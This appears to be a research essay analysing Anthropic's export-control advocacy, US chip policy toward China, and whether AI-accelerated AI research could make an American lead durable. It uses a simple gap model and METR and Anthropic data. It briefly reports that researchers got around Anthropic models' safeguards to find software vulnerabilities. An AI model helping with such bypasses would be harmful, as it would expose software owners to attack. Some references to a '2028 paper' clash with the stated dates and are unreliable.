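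A month later, Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) cited press reports that Nvidia had shipped about 1 million H20s to China in 2024, worth $12 billion, and that Chinese companies had ordered another 1.3 million. Counting only arithmetic speed, 1 million H20s match about 150,000 H100s. The $12 billion, spent openly on a legal chip, was more than the $10 billion of chip purchases that Amodei had argued a buyer would struggle to hide.

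In April 2025 the government began to require licences for Nvidia's H20 chip, which Anthropic applauded. Trump administration officials had reportedly been discussing such a step since January, before Anthropic's submission. In July Nvidia announced that the government would let it resume sales, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

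Anthropic's other main request in March was that countries with a high risk of chip smuggling sign an agreement with the US government before hosting data centres with more than 50,000 chips from US companies. DeepSeek's whole reported fleet was roughly that size. The agreement would require these countries to align their export controls with American ones, take security measures against smuggling to China, and stop their companies from working with the Chinese military. The administration set no general requirement of this kind and instead negotiated with individual countries. In May 2025, the United Arab Emirates promised to protect American technology from diversion as part of a wider AI deal.

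Anthropic also asked for better security at AI companies, including faster security clearances and channels for sharing threat intelligence. It warned that the theft of "even a single frontier model" could significantly harm the export control regime. Readers of Amodei's essay had raised the same worry.

### The Diffusion Rule

BIS published the Diffusion Rule in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies were in Tier 1 and faced few restrictions. Most other countries, including India, Switzerland and Poland, were in Tier 2, and the rule limited how many advanced chips each could import. China and other adversaries were in Tier 3 and faced strict controls.

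A buyer in a Tier 2 country could still order up to about 1,700 H100s, worth some $40 million, without a licence, and these orders did not count towards the country's cap. In *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), Anthropic worried that smugglers would place several orders just under the limit. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, so two such orders would have been more than enough to train a similar model if the chips had reached China. Anthropic wanted a lower limit but left the figure to the End-User Review Committee, the group of government departments that decides who goes on the Entity List.

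Anthropic also wanted more money for enforcement at BIS. It asked the government to loosen the rule for Tier 2 countries with secure data centres, letting them get more chips if they signed anti-smuggling agreements. Above all, it asked the government not to pause the rule while considering changes, because Chinese companies were already stockpiling chips ahead of the compliance date of 15 May 2025.

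Anthropic supported a worldwide rule mainly because Chinese buyers used shell companies in third countries, which controls on China alone could not reach. It also expected the benefits to grow, because the rule would hold China at the existing technology threshold while American chips improved. By 2027, it said, countries with older chips might face training costs ten times higher. Anthropic also presented the stakes as higher than in January, when Amodei's essay called it "unclear" whether a lead would last. Anthropic now told the government in its submission that the first nation with powerful AI "will gain a decisive strategic advantage".

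Anthropic also argued that there were not enough chips and electrical equipment to build large data centres both in the US and abroad. Without caps on chip exports, it said, construction would move overseas, as the manufacture of solar panels and batteries had. This industrial policy argument has little to do with smuggling, and it applies to India or Switzerland as much as to any country that might pass chips to China. It also suited American AI companies, which were short of chips at the time.

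Some of the supporting evidence was weak. Anthropic quoted DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who called the chip embargo his main constraint and said that Chinese companies might need two to four times as much computing power for the same results. In its public summary, Anthropic attributed this extra need to the restrictions. But Liang attributed at least part of it to less efficient use of data, a weakness in training methods that better chips would not remove.

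Some of Anthropic's smuggling examples were vivid but not very relevant. It mentioned processors hidden in a fake pregnancy belly and graphics chips packed with live lobsters. According to the headline in Anthropic's footnote, the belly held about 200 Intel processors of a type made for ordinary computers. Another case involved 53,000 chips worth $12 million, or about $230 each, roughly a hundredth of the price of an H100. A Singapore prosecution over $390 million worth of servers, which Anthropic said were bound for DeepSeek, was much better evidence.

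An Nvidia spokesperson told CNBC that American firms should concentrate on innovation instead of telling "tall tales" about baby bumps and lobsters. The spokesperson added that China had half of the world's AI researchers and that America could not win in AI by manipulating regulators. Nvidia had a point about those two stories, but its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has since accepted the broader claim about smuggling. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, he said he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia's chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He had never acknowledged this before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

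The government did not take Anthropic's advice on the rule. On 13 May 2025, two weeks after the submission and two days before companies had to comply, BIS began to rescind it and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The Commerce Department justified the rescission by saying the rule "would have stifled American innovation" and burdened companies with new requirements, as quoted in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026). Chip companies and friendly governments had also protested against the rule. BIS promised a replacement, which came 18 months later.

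### Should American companies sell chips to China?

The argument for selling American chips to China is about what Chinese companies would do without them. AI developers write software to suit the chips they have, and moving it to another company's chips is slow and expensive. If Chinese developers can buy from Nvidia, they have less reason to switch to Huawei, and Huawei earns less money to improve its products. If they can't, Huawei gets a large home market with little competition and may later sell its chips around the world. In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the US should sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told senators that the US is best served when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology, as long as America gets the best chips first and has access to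 more of them than any other country. Nvidia would earn a great deal from such a policy.

Anthropic's fullest answer came from Tarun Chhabra, its head of national security, who had worked on technology policy in Biden's National Security Council. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, his testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 2 December 2025, Chhabra (2025) said that China would not let itself become dependent. He described its stated strategy of "dual circulation" as aiming to free China from foreign suppliers while making other countries rely on Chinese ones. He expected China to buy American chips only until its own were good enough, and then to compete abroad with subsidised products, as it had in 5G telephone networks.

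Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20, which supports Chhabra's reading, since a government content to depend on Nvidia would not have done so. But this also weakens Anthropic's case a little. If China will give up some computing power now to build its own industry faster, then allowing Nvidia to sell there benefits China less than Anthropic assumed.

Chhabra welcomed the administration's refusal to sell Blackwell chips, Nvidia's newer generation, and urged it to refuse H200-class chips from any manufacturer too. He compared relaxing the controls to letting China into the World Trade Organization, which he considered a strategic mistake. Six days later, in December, President Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales to approved customers in China, with the government taking 25% of the revenue. The H200 matches the H100's arithmetic speed and has more and faster memory. Its performance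 score is more than six times that of the H20, which the administration had restricted in April.

BIS put the decision into effect in January 2026, replacing the presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review under conditions set out in the Federal Register (2026). A manufacturer can sell China and Macau no more than half as much of a product as it ships to American users, and those sales must not delay American orders. An independent laboratory must test every shipment, and the buyer must screen its own customers. Applicants must also list any remote users with a parent company in China, Russia or several other countries. These conditions address military use and domestic shortages but do little about Anthropic's main concern, that lawful Chinese companies would use the chips to train better models.

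That same month, in *The adolescence of technology*, Amodei dismissed the idea that America wins by spreading its technology. He compared it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing had made the missile casings. The comparison holds only if advanced AI is like a weapon, which is what the two sides dispute. Someone who regards AI chips as ordinary, if important, industrial goods has no reason to accept it.

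In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic responded to the worry that controls speed up China's own chip industry by pointing out that Beijing had launched its main chip programmes years before the controls. It also cited an executive at a large Chinese cloud company, who said that the supply of American chips mattered enormously to Chinese AI and dismissed the idea that imports would slow China's progress towards self-sufficiency. The older programmes show that China would have tried to build its own chips without the controls, but it might not have tried as hard, because a ban gives Chinese AI companies a reason to buy from Huawei that subsidies alone did not.

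### Chipmaking machines, rented chips and copied models

Chhabra's testimony also covered chipmaking equipment, which he called the most durable leverage the US has, because a country can stockpile or smuggle chips but would find it exceptionally difficult to build a full set of the machines. He wanted American allies to match US restrictions, and he wanted those restrictions to apply to all of China instead of particular factories and to include spare parts and servicing. A servicing ban would affect machines that Chinese factories already own, which most earlier rules did not cover.

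He also asked the government to restrict remote access to chips, and to consider restricting Chinese companies' access to the best American models, as Anthropic had already done with Claude. Finally, he proposed voluntary international standards for "trusted AI", under which developers would test models before release and publish the results. He expected these standards to lead allied countries to prefer American models. The standards could improve safety, but they would also give Anthropic a sales advantage.

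In the May 2026 paper, Anthropic asked the government to act in three areas. The first was closing the gaps that let Chinese companies use smuggled chips, foreign data centres and chipmaking equipment. The second was acting against distillation, for example by making clear in law that harvesting a model's outputs in this way is illegal and by helping American companies share information about attempts to do it. The third was promoting exports of American AI hardware and models to the rest of the world.

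The export request is in tension with the company's position a year earlier. In April 2025 Anthropic defended caps on chip sales to most of the world, partly because they would keep data centres in America. By May 2026 it wanted American hardware in other countries before Chinese suppliers got there, which brought it closer to Nvidia on every market except China. In June, however, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei criticised the habit of treating AI as a tool of trade policy for spreading American technology around the world. The May request and the June criticism are compatible if exports go only to trusted partners, but their emphasis is clearly different.

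### Export controls on Claude

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's own models. It told the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The order covered foreigners inside the US and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

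Press reports traced the order to an American company's warning that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards and could use the models to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Anthropic considered the weaknesses minor and common to other companies' models. On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners from the order for Mythos 5. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, as Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reported.

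Anthropic had asked for limits on access by Chinese companies, but the June order covered every foreigner, including citizens of close allies. The order also relied on a new legal theory, that access to a model is an export. Mayer Brown, a law firm, pointed out that BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over a network was not an export unless the user also received its source code or underlying technology. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued on the grounds that the department had exceeded its powers.

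### The remote-access rule

Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres raised a similar legal problem. On 31 May 2026 BIS reminded exporters that they needed a licence to ship advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever the recipient was. The requirement, which Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* traces to November 2023, did not cover renting chips in those data centres.

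The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts remote access by controlling the shipment of the chips themselves, which avoids the question of whether remote use is an export. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is a combined performance score of 12 million, which is roughly 760 H100s with a score of about 15,800 each. DeepSeek's cluster for V3 would have scored almost three times the threshold.

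BIS counts linked data centres as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a large cluster between connected buildings. A Chinese company could still rent smaller numbers of chips in several unconnected data centres. Those chips would help it serve customers, but they would be much less useful for training a large model without fast links between the sites. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule's effect on them will depend on how often BIS grants one.

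The new rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies operating there. All five countries had been in Tier 2 of the Diffusion Rule. Anthropic had supported licensing for the whole of Tier 2, so this requirement is much narrower than what it wanted. The new rule also formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including its controls on the weights of advanced models. In April 2025, Anthropic had asked for restrictions on some model weights.

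The government did what Chhabra and the 2028 paper had requested on remote access, but there is no evidence that it did so at Anthropic's urging. BIS (2026) attributed the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council and did not mention the company. The government also faced other pressures. Morrison Foerster placed the rule in the context of worldwide attention to chips diverted to China and predictions of intense scrutiny by Congress. Shortly before the rule's release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the rule could help the department answer its critics.

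### The bills before Congress

In his June 2026 essay, Amodei called the OVERWATCH and MATCH bills "a good first step". The AI OVERWATCH Act would stop American companies from selling Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The administration already refuses such sales, so the bill's immediate effect would be to keep it from reversing that policy, as it did with the H20. The bill would not end case-by-case sales of the H200, which Anthropic had specifically opposed.

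The MATCH Act covers chipmaking machines and comes closer to what Chhabra requested. It would give allied governments 150 days to adopt controls as strict as American ones, and would penalise foreign companies if those governments did not, according to 葉 (2026), in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*. The main targets are deep ultraviolet lithography machines, the older type that Chinese factories rely on, and the servicing that keeps them running. ASML makes about 20% of its sales in China, and JPMorgan estimated that the bill could cut the company's 2028 revenue by 10%. The bill's leading supporter in the Senate is Pete Ricketts, who chaired the hearing at which Chhabra testified. His support shows that he and Chhabra share a view, but not that either persuaded the other.

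Supporters have attached both bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported the move to include three export control measures. The third, the Chip Security Act, is meant to make it easier to find out where exported chips end up. On 3 December, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal described Scott's approval as the last one the sponsors needed. On 5 December the bills were still not law, but congressional leaders hoped to hold a final vote on the defence package before the holiday recess.

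European governments object to MATCH. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies should agree on export controls through consultation, and the Dutch government called the bill an unacceptable extension of American law beyond U.S. borders. Amodei had also written that democracies should coordinate their controls and share chips and machines freely within a coalition. MATCH might produce common controls faster than negotiation would, but only by threatening the Netherlands, which makes the most important machines.

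## When a temporary lead grows and when it closes

Most of the measures Anthropic requested would leave Chinese companies with less computing power. By itself, a shortage causes only a fixed delay, such as the 21 months implied by an 11-fold shortage at the rate of progress Amodei assumed. For the lead to be "durable," as Anthropic claims, American companies also have to discover improvements faster than Chinese ones do, and keep the benefit of each one long enough to discover the next.

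### From more chips to faster research

The May 2026 paper describes a loop in which companies use compute to run experiments, and the experiments lead to better algorithms, which Anthropic calls "both a function and a multiplier of compute". As models do more of the research, the company with the best model also has the best research assistant, and the company with the most chips can run the most copies of it.

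More compute does not speed up research in proportion, however. Some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, and running other training runs in parallel doesn't make a long one finish sooner. Extra researchers, human or AI, also tend to duplicate each other's work or pursue less promising ideas.

According to Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, a leading US company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this may give it something like 1.9 times the research speed if the two companies' models are equally good. This is close to a square-root rule, under which a company needs four times the compute to double its research speed. Parrack puts total US compute at about nine times China's, but compares single companies because several American competitors divide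 the US total. If China pooled its chips in one project and the US did not, the 3.5-fold advantage would shrink.

The square-root relationship between compute and research speed may not hold for long. Compute is now mainly used for experiments, while people still do much of the thinking. Once AI does the thinking too, chips will supply both. If the two matter equally, research speed could rise almost in proportion to compute, with some loss from working in parallel. A 3.5-fold compute advantage would then make research up to 3.5 times as fast.

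### A simple model of the gap

The following model is only an illustration, and neither Anthropic nor Forethought has proposed it. It has one leader and one follower. G is the gap between them, measured in months of progress that the follower could make unaided. The leader's research speed is s times the follower's. Each month the follower also closes a share k of the gap by copying, which covers everything from reading papers and hiring staff to distillation and theft. Then:

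dG/dt = (s − 1) − kG

While the gap is small there is little to copy, so a faster leader pulls away. As the gap widens, copying brings in more each month, until it cancels the leader's extra speed. The gap then settles at:

G = (s − 1) / k

With s = 1.9 and k = 0.1, the gap settles at 9 months. With the same s, it settles at 12 months if k is 0.075 and at 24 months if k is about 0.04.

Anthropic's target of 12–24 months is harder to reach than this suggests, because it refers to calendar time, and a follower that copies can cover 9 months of unaided progress in less than 9 months. At the settled point, the follower advances by 1.9 months of progress every month, 1 from its own research and 0.9 from copying, so it is 4.7 calendar months behind.

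| Share of the gap copied each month (k) | Settled gap, in months of unaided progress | Delay in calendar months |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 4.7 |
| 7.5% | 12 | 6.3 |
| 3.75% | 24 | 12.6 |
| 2% | 45 | 23.7 |

On the calendar measure, Anthropic's target requires a k of roughly 0.02 to 0.04. Reducing copying extends the lead more than extra speed does. The calendar delay equals (1 − 1/s)/k, so halving k doubles the delay, while doubling s from 1.9 to 3.8 increases it by only a little over half. With k at 0.1, the follower would be less than ten months behind however fast the leader was. This assumes that a follower can absorb a tenth of any gap each month. In practice it would run short of chips to test and train what it had copied, so the model probably understates the follower's delay when the gap is large.

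So far nothing compounds. To include Anthropic's loop, suppose that each month of lead raises the leader's relative speed by a further b, because its better models do better research:

dG/dt = (s − 1) + bG − kG

If b is smaller than k, the gap still settles, but at the higher level of (s − 1)/(k − b). With k = 0.1 and b = 0.05, it settles at 18 months instead of 9. If b exceeds k, the gap grows without limit.

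Suppose China later obtained as many chips as the US, so that s fell to 1. With k = 0.1, half of the American lead would disappear in seven months without compounding, and in fourteen months with b = 0.05. If b were larger than k, the lead would keep growing even after the chip advantage that created it had gone. Only in that case would a temporary lead become a durable advantage in Amodei's sense. In the first two cases, the lead lasts as long as the chip shortage and then fades.

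*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), a paper on agreements to pause AI by an economist at Texas A&M University, uses a more elaborate model with the same basic structure. The follower closes 10.6% of the gap each month and gets 81% of its initial progress by copying, compared with 47% in the illustration above. The similarity between 10.6% and 10% is not evidence for either figure, because Gan chose 10.6% to fit a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that scenario, the follower is six months behind but would need a year to catch a leader that stopped, since there is less to copy as the follower gets closer. Gan also finds that a leader that slows down will eventually be overtaken unless it advances at least as fast as the follower does through its own research alone.

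### How quickly can a follower copy?

No one has measured k directly, but some examples show how long copying takes. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although little information was public. Several companies built reasoning models within months of o1's release, some with a fraction of the compute. With a k of 0.1, copying alone would halve a gap in about seven months, so 0.1 may well be too low for single breakthroughs.

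A frontier model combines many improvements, though, and some of them stay secret. Even a company that learned all of them on the day of release would have to train a new model, which might take three months, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. Epoch AI also points out that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. If they could copy what worked, they would not need so many experiments.

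To close the gap, copying also has to help the follower more than the leader. American companies can read DeepSeek's papers as easily as Chinese companies can read theirs. And some algorithms are more useful to whoever has more chips. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a made-up example in which mixture of experts, the design that DeepSeek used for V3, makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. A follower that copies such an algorithm but lacks the chips for the larger run gets only part of the benefit.

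Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap by "several times", and doubts that all the methods of catching up combined would close it. Distillation needs access to the leader's models, and a leader can keep its best model for itself or for selected customers. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American development would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill and worse algorithms to steal. In the model, slowing the leader also slows the follower, because the follower gains less each month when the gap is smaller.

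Theft of a model's weights is different, because it can remove most of the gap at once. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take it overnight, and cites a 2024 study by the research institute RAND to argue that frontier companies are not on track to protect themselves against a state. With s = 1.9 and k = 0.1, a leader whose 9-month gap fell to zero would need about seven months to rebuild half of it. A theft every year or two would keep the lead well below its settled level, whatever the difference in research speed.

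The model leaves out the follower's shortage of training chips, which copying algorithms does not remove. If a company has 3.5 times less training compute and costs fall fourfold a year, the shortage puts it about 11 months behind. Adding the model's 4.7 months gives a delay of more than 15 months, but Anthropic estimated the lead in May 2026 at "at least several months". At least one of these assumptions therefore probably favours the leader too much. Chinese companies may copy more than a tenth of the gap each month, or distillation and rented chips may make up for much of their shortage.

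### How much AI already speeds up AI research

The value of b depends on how much a better model helps its developer build the next one. When Amodei wrote his essay in January 2025, Claude wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that by May 2026 Claude wrote over 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code without measuring their value. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that the latest model let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic expects that the true figure was somewhat lower.

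The report also describes tests of how well AI models do research. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. In another experiment, Claude agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours of work, using about $18,000 of compute. But humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

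Choosing what to work on remains harder for the models. Anthropic took 129 moments at which one of its researchers had gone down a wrong path and asked Claude what it would have done next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the human's choice 64% of the time. This sample favored the model because the human had chosen badly in each case. On 127 moments when the human had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

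These figures don't measure how much faster Anthropic's models are improving. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure that in a study of the company between August and October 2026. It examined internal data on released and unreleased models, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's (2026) summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

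The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders also cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the information could accelerate other AI developers, so the redactions were themselves an attempt to keep k low.

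The result surprised even people who had followed the question closely. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

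A twofold increase in overall progress implies a much larger speedup of the researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the arithmetic:

1. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more training compute. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, they have to improve about two to three times as fast for the total to double.
2. Better algorithms come from both researchers' labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the compute for experiments is unchanged, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or about four to nine times.
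3. The easiest ideas go first, so holding the faster pace takes more and more effort. Cotra's rough estimate for late 2026 is therefore about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a speedup of about twelvefold from internal models. The agreement is encouraging, but Anthropic acknowledges that such self-reports have been too high before.

METR's results also allow a very rough guess at b. A year at twice the old pace covers 24 months of old progress. If AI was adding about 0.8 to the pace by the end of that year, each month of progress added about 0.03. METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 gives values from below 0.01 to about 0.04. These are all well below a k of 0.1. With k at that level, a b of 0.03 would make the gap settle at about 13 months of unaided progress instead of 9. But the values overlap with the k of 0.02 to 0.04 that Anthropic's 12–24 months would require. If the US did suppress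 copying that far, a self-reinforcing lead would become a realistic possibility.

This guess is probably too high for a contest with China, because METR compared Anthropic with its own past, and Chinese companies also use AI in their research. Some of them use American models, according to the 2028 paper. A follower that can rent the leader's best public model gets much of its benefit, so b should mostly count the advantage from models the leader has not released. Measurements may not settle the matter soon, because the relevant abilities of public models are also getting harder to measure, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

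### Can the acceleration sustain itself?

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion." Economists have since pointed out that progress could instead slow down, even in a fully automated laboratory, if each improvement is harder to find than the last.

Much of the work on this question uses a quantity called the returns to research, r. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives it as r = λ/β, where λ measures how much faster discoveries come when research effort rises and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Over the long run, r is the percentage by which efficiency improves for every 1% increase in research effort. If r is below 1, and AI supplies research effort only in proportion to its efficiency, progress fades. If r is above 1, each round of improvement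 comes faster than the one before. This simple version counts only thinking, not experiments, which could slow the process, or growth in compute, which could speed it up.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) multiply the returns to research by how much research effort rises when models improve and by how much models improve when algorithms become more efficient. If the product exceeds 1, acceleration sustains itself without any growth in staff or chips. On Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, this means each additional point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Their back-of-the-envelope estimate for the period since coding agents launched is about 9%, so the loop was not yet self-sustaining, but they found that it had been getting stronger.

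That paper appeared in September 2026, before METR's assessment of Anthropic, and the two are compatible. AI can double the pace of progress while the company is adding chips and staff, and the acceleration could still fade if chips and staff stopped growing. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion? (2026)* similarly concludes from limited data that diminishing returns would not prevent an explosion, and that the gains from newer systems are probably approaching the threshold without having reached it.

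Compute is the most disputed obstacle. The same paper finds that a software-driven explosion is probably impossible if useful experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs, and that nobody knows whether they must. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Whitfill and Wu, tried to estimate how easily researchers' labour can replace compute, using changes in the relative price of the two. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

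This dispute is a problem for Anthropic's argument, because the answer that strengthens one half weakens the other. If research needs a lot of compute for experiments, chip controls hold China back more, but better models speed up research less unless they come with more chips. If clever models can make progress with few experiments, the loop is stronger, but a country with fewer chips can run it too. A durable lead is most plausible if models greatly speed up research but still need large numbers of chips to do it.

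Other obstacles could make an acceleration temporary. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research in which some tasks still need people. AI has to both increase effective compute and take over the remaining human tasks, and the slower of the two limits the research in the long run. Anthropic has met a small version of this problem. Once Claude was writing most of the code, human review became a bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves one part of the work and progress then slows until the rest catches up. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can become at most twice as fast.

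They also describe a financial loop in which better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which produce better models. This loop could strengthen a lead even if AI did no research, and it is one reason export controls and competition for customers belong to the same argument. In the model above, it would raise s as the gap widened, just as b does.

Most of this theory is about one developer or the world as a whole, so it doesn't directly show who would gain. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) is an exception, because it gives each actor its own self-improvement loop and adds transfers between actors, much like b and k. Small differences in the strength of these loops accumulate when laboratories are closed and exchange little, so the laboratories gradually diverge. If improvements spread between them, the acceleration spreads too.

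### The case that controls only buy time

A sceptic can accept that AI will speed up AI research and still deny that a lead will last. Suppose two companies have equal talent and chips, one starts six months earlier, and neither copies the other. The second company reaches each level of capability six months after the first, however fast AI improves itself, because its own models speed up its research in the same way when they reach the same level. If the second company copies the first, the gap is shorter than six months.

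The illustrative model holds the follower's own speed fixed, which exaggerates how far a leader could pull ahead. Even so, when b exceeds k in the model, the follower reaches each level less than 1/k months after the leader, because a wider gap gives it more to copy. The difference in their capability at any one moment, however, grows without limit. For example, if the follower stays six months behind and capability by some measure doubles every six months, the leader is twice as capable. If capability doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable with the same six-month lead.

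Falling costs also support the sceptic. CNAS, a Washington think tank, estimated that the cost of training a model of given ability falls about 1,000-fold in five years, nearly the same as Amodei's fourfold a year. But part of that fall comes from better hardware, which a country without access to new chips would miss. CNAS therefore expected that denying hardware to China would widen the relative gap over time.

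Faster research can even shorten the delay that a chip shortage causes, as long as the better algorithms reach China. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, so that costs fell 16-fold a year instead of fourfold, an 11-fold shortage of compute would delay China by about 10 months instead of 21. Cunningham and colleagues cite a recent estimate that algorithmic progress is already tenfold a year, which would make the delay about 12 months. If American companies could keep the algorithms secret, faster research would lengthen their lead. The effect on the lead therefore depends largely on secrecy, which export controls on chips do little to improve.

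Supporters of controls can reply that a temporary lead may be enough if it comes at the right time. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecasts that the crucial period for an intelligence explosion will be 2027–2028, when the Chinese chipmaker SMIC will still be catching up. If so, it matters little whether China has competitive chips in 2035. This reply is reasonable, but it differs from the claim in Amodei's essay, which suggested that a lead might last because AI builds better AI. The reply works only if the US does something decisive with its lead before China catches up.

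It also requires a lead in the right abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. An AI company's models might improve faster and faster at work that a computer can check, such as making code run faster, but much more slowly at running a factory or a military supply line. The self-improvement loop would be real, and the company would pull far ahead on research benchmarks, but the effect on national power would be much smaller.

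## Do the controls hold down China's computing power?

A lasting American lead would require export controls that keep China short of compute. In January 2025, Amodei called well-enforced controls "the only thing" that could stop China from getting millions of chips. Researchers have since estimated China's compute from sales figures, customs records, indictments and satellite images. They agree that the US has much more, but their estimates of the US-to-China ratio range from 3:1 to about 14:1.

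Most estimates of China's computing power are in H100 equivalents. A chip's H100 equivalent is the number of 8-bit operations it can perform per second divided by the H100's figure, so an H20 counts as about 0.15 of an H100. This measure ignores memory and software, so it undervalues the H20 and probably overvalues Huawei's chips, whose software is much less mature than Nvidia's.

### How big is the American advantage?

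The lowest US-to-China ratio comes from counting chips without adjusting for their power. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimated that the US would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. The gap in compute is wider. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimated that the US had 77% of total compute and China 12%. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes an October 2026 estimate, based on customs records and Chinese production figures, that 72% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the US and about 10% in China.

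*美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) explained that customs records are useful here because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging. It reported that China had about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, and that the American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reported that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while five American companies owned more than 70%. These figures leave out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (spring 2026) included both and concluded that China could use about 2.8 million H100 equivalents out of a world total of 20 million.

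| Source | What it counts | Date | US to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | number of chips | end of 2025 | 3 to 1 |
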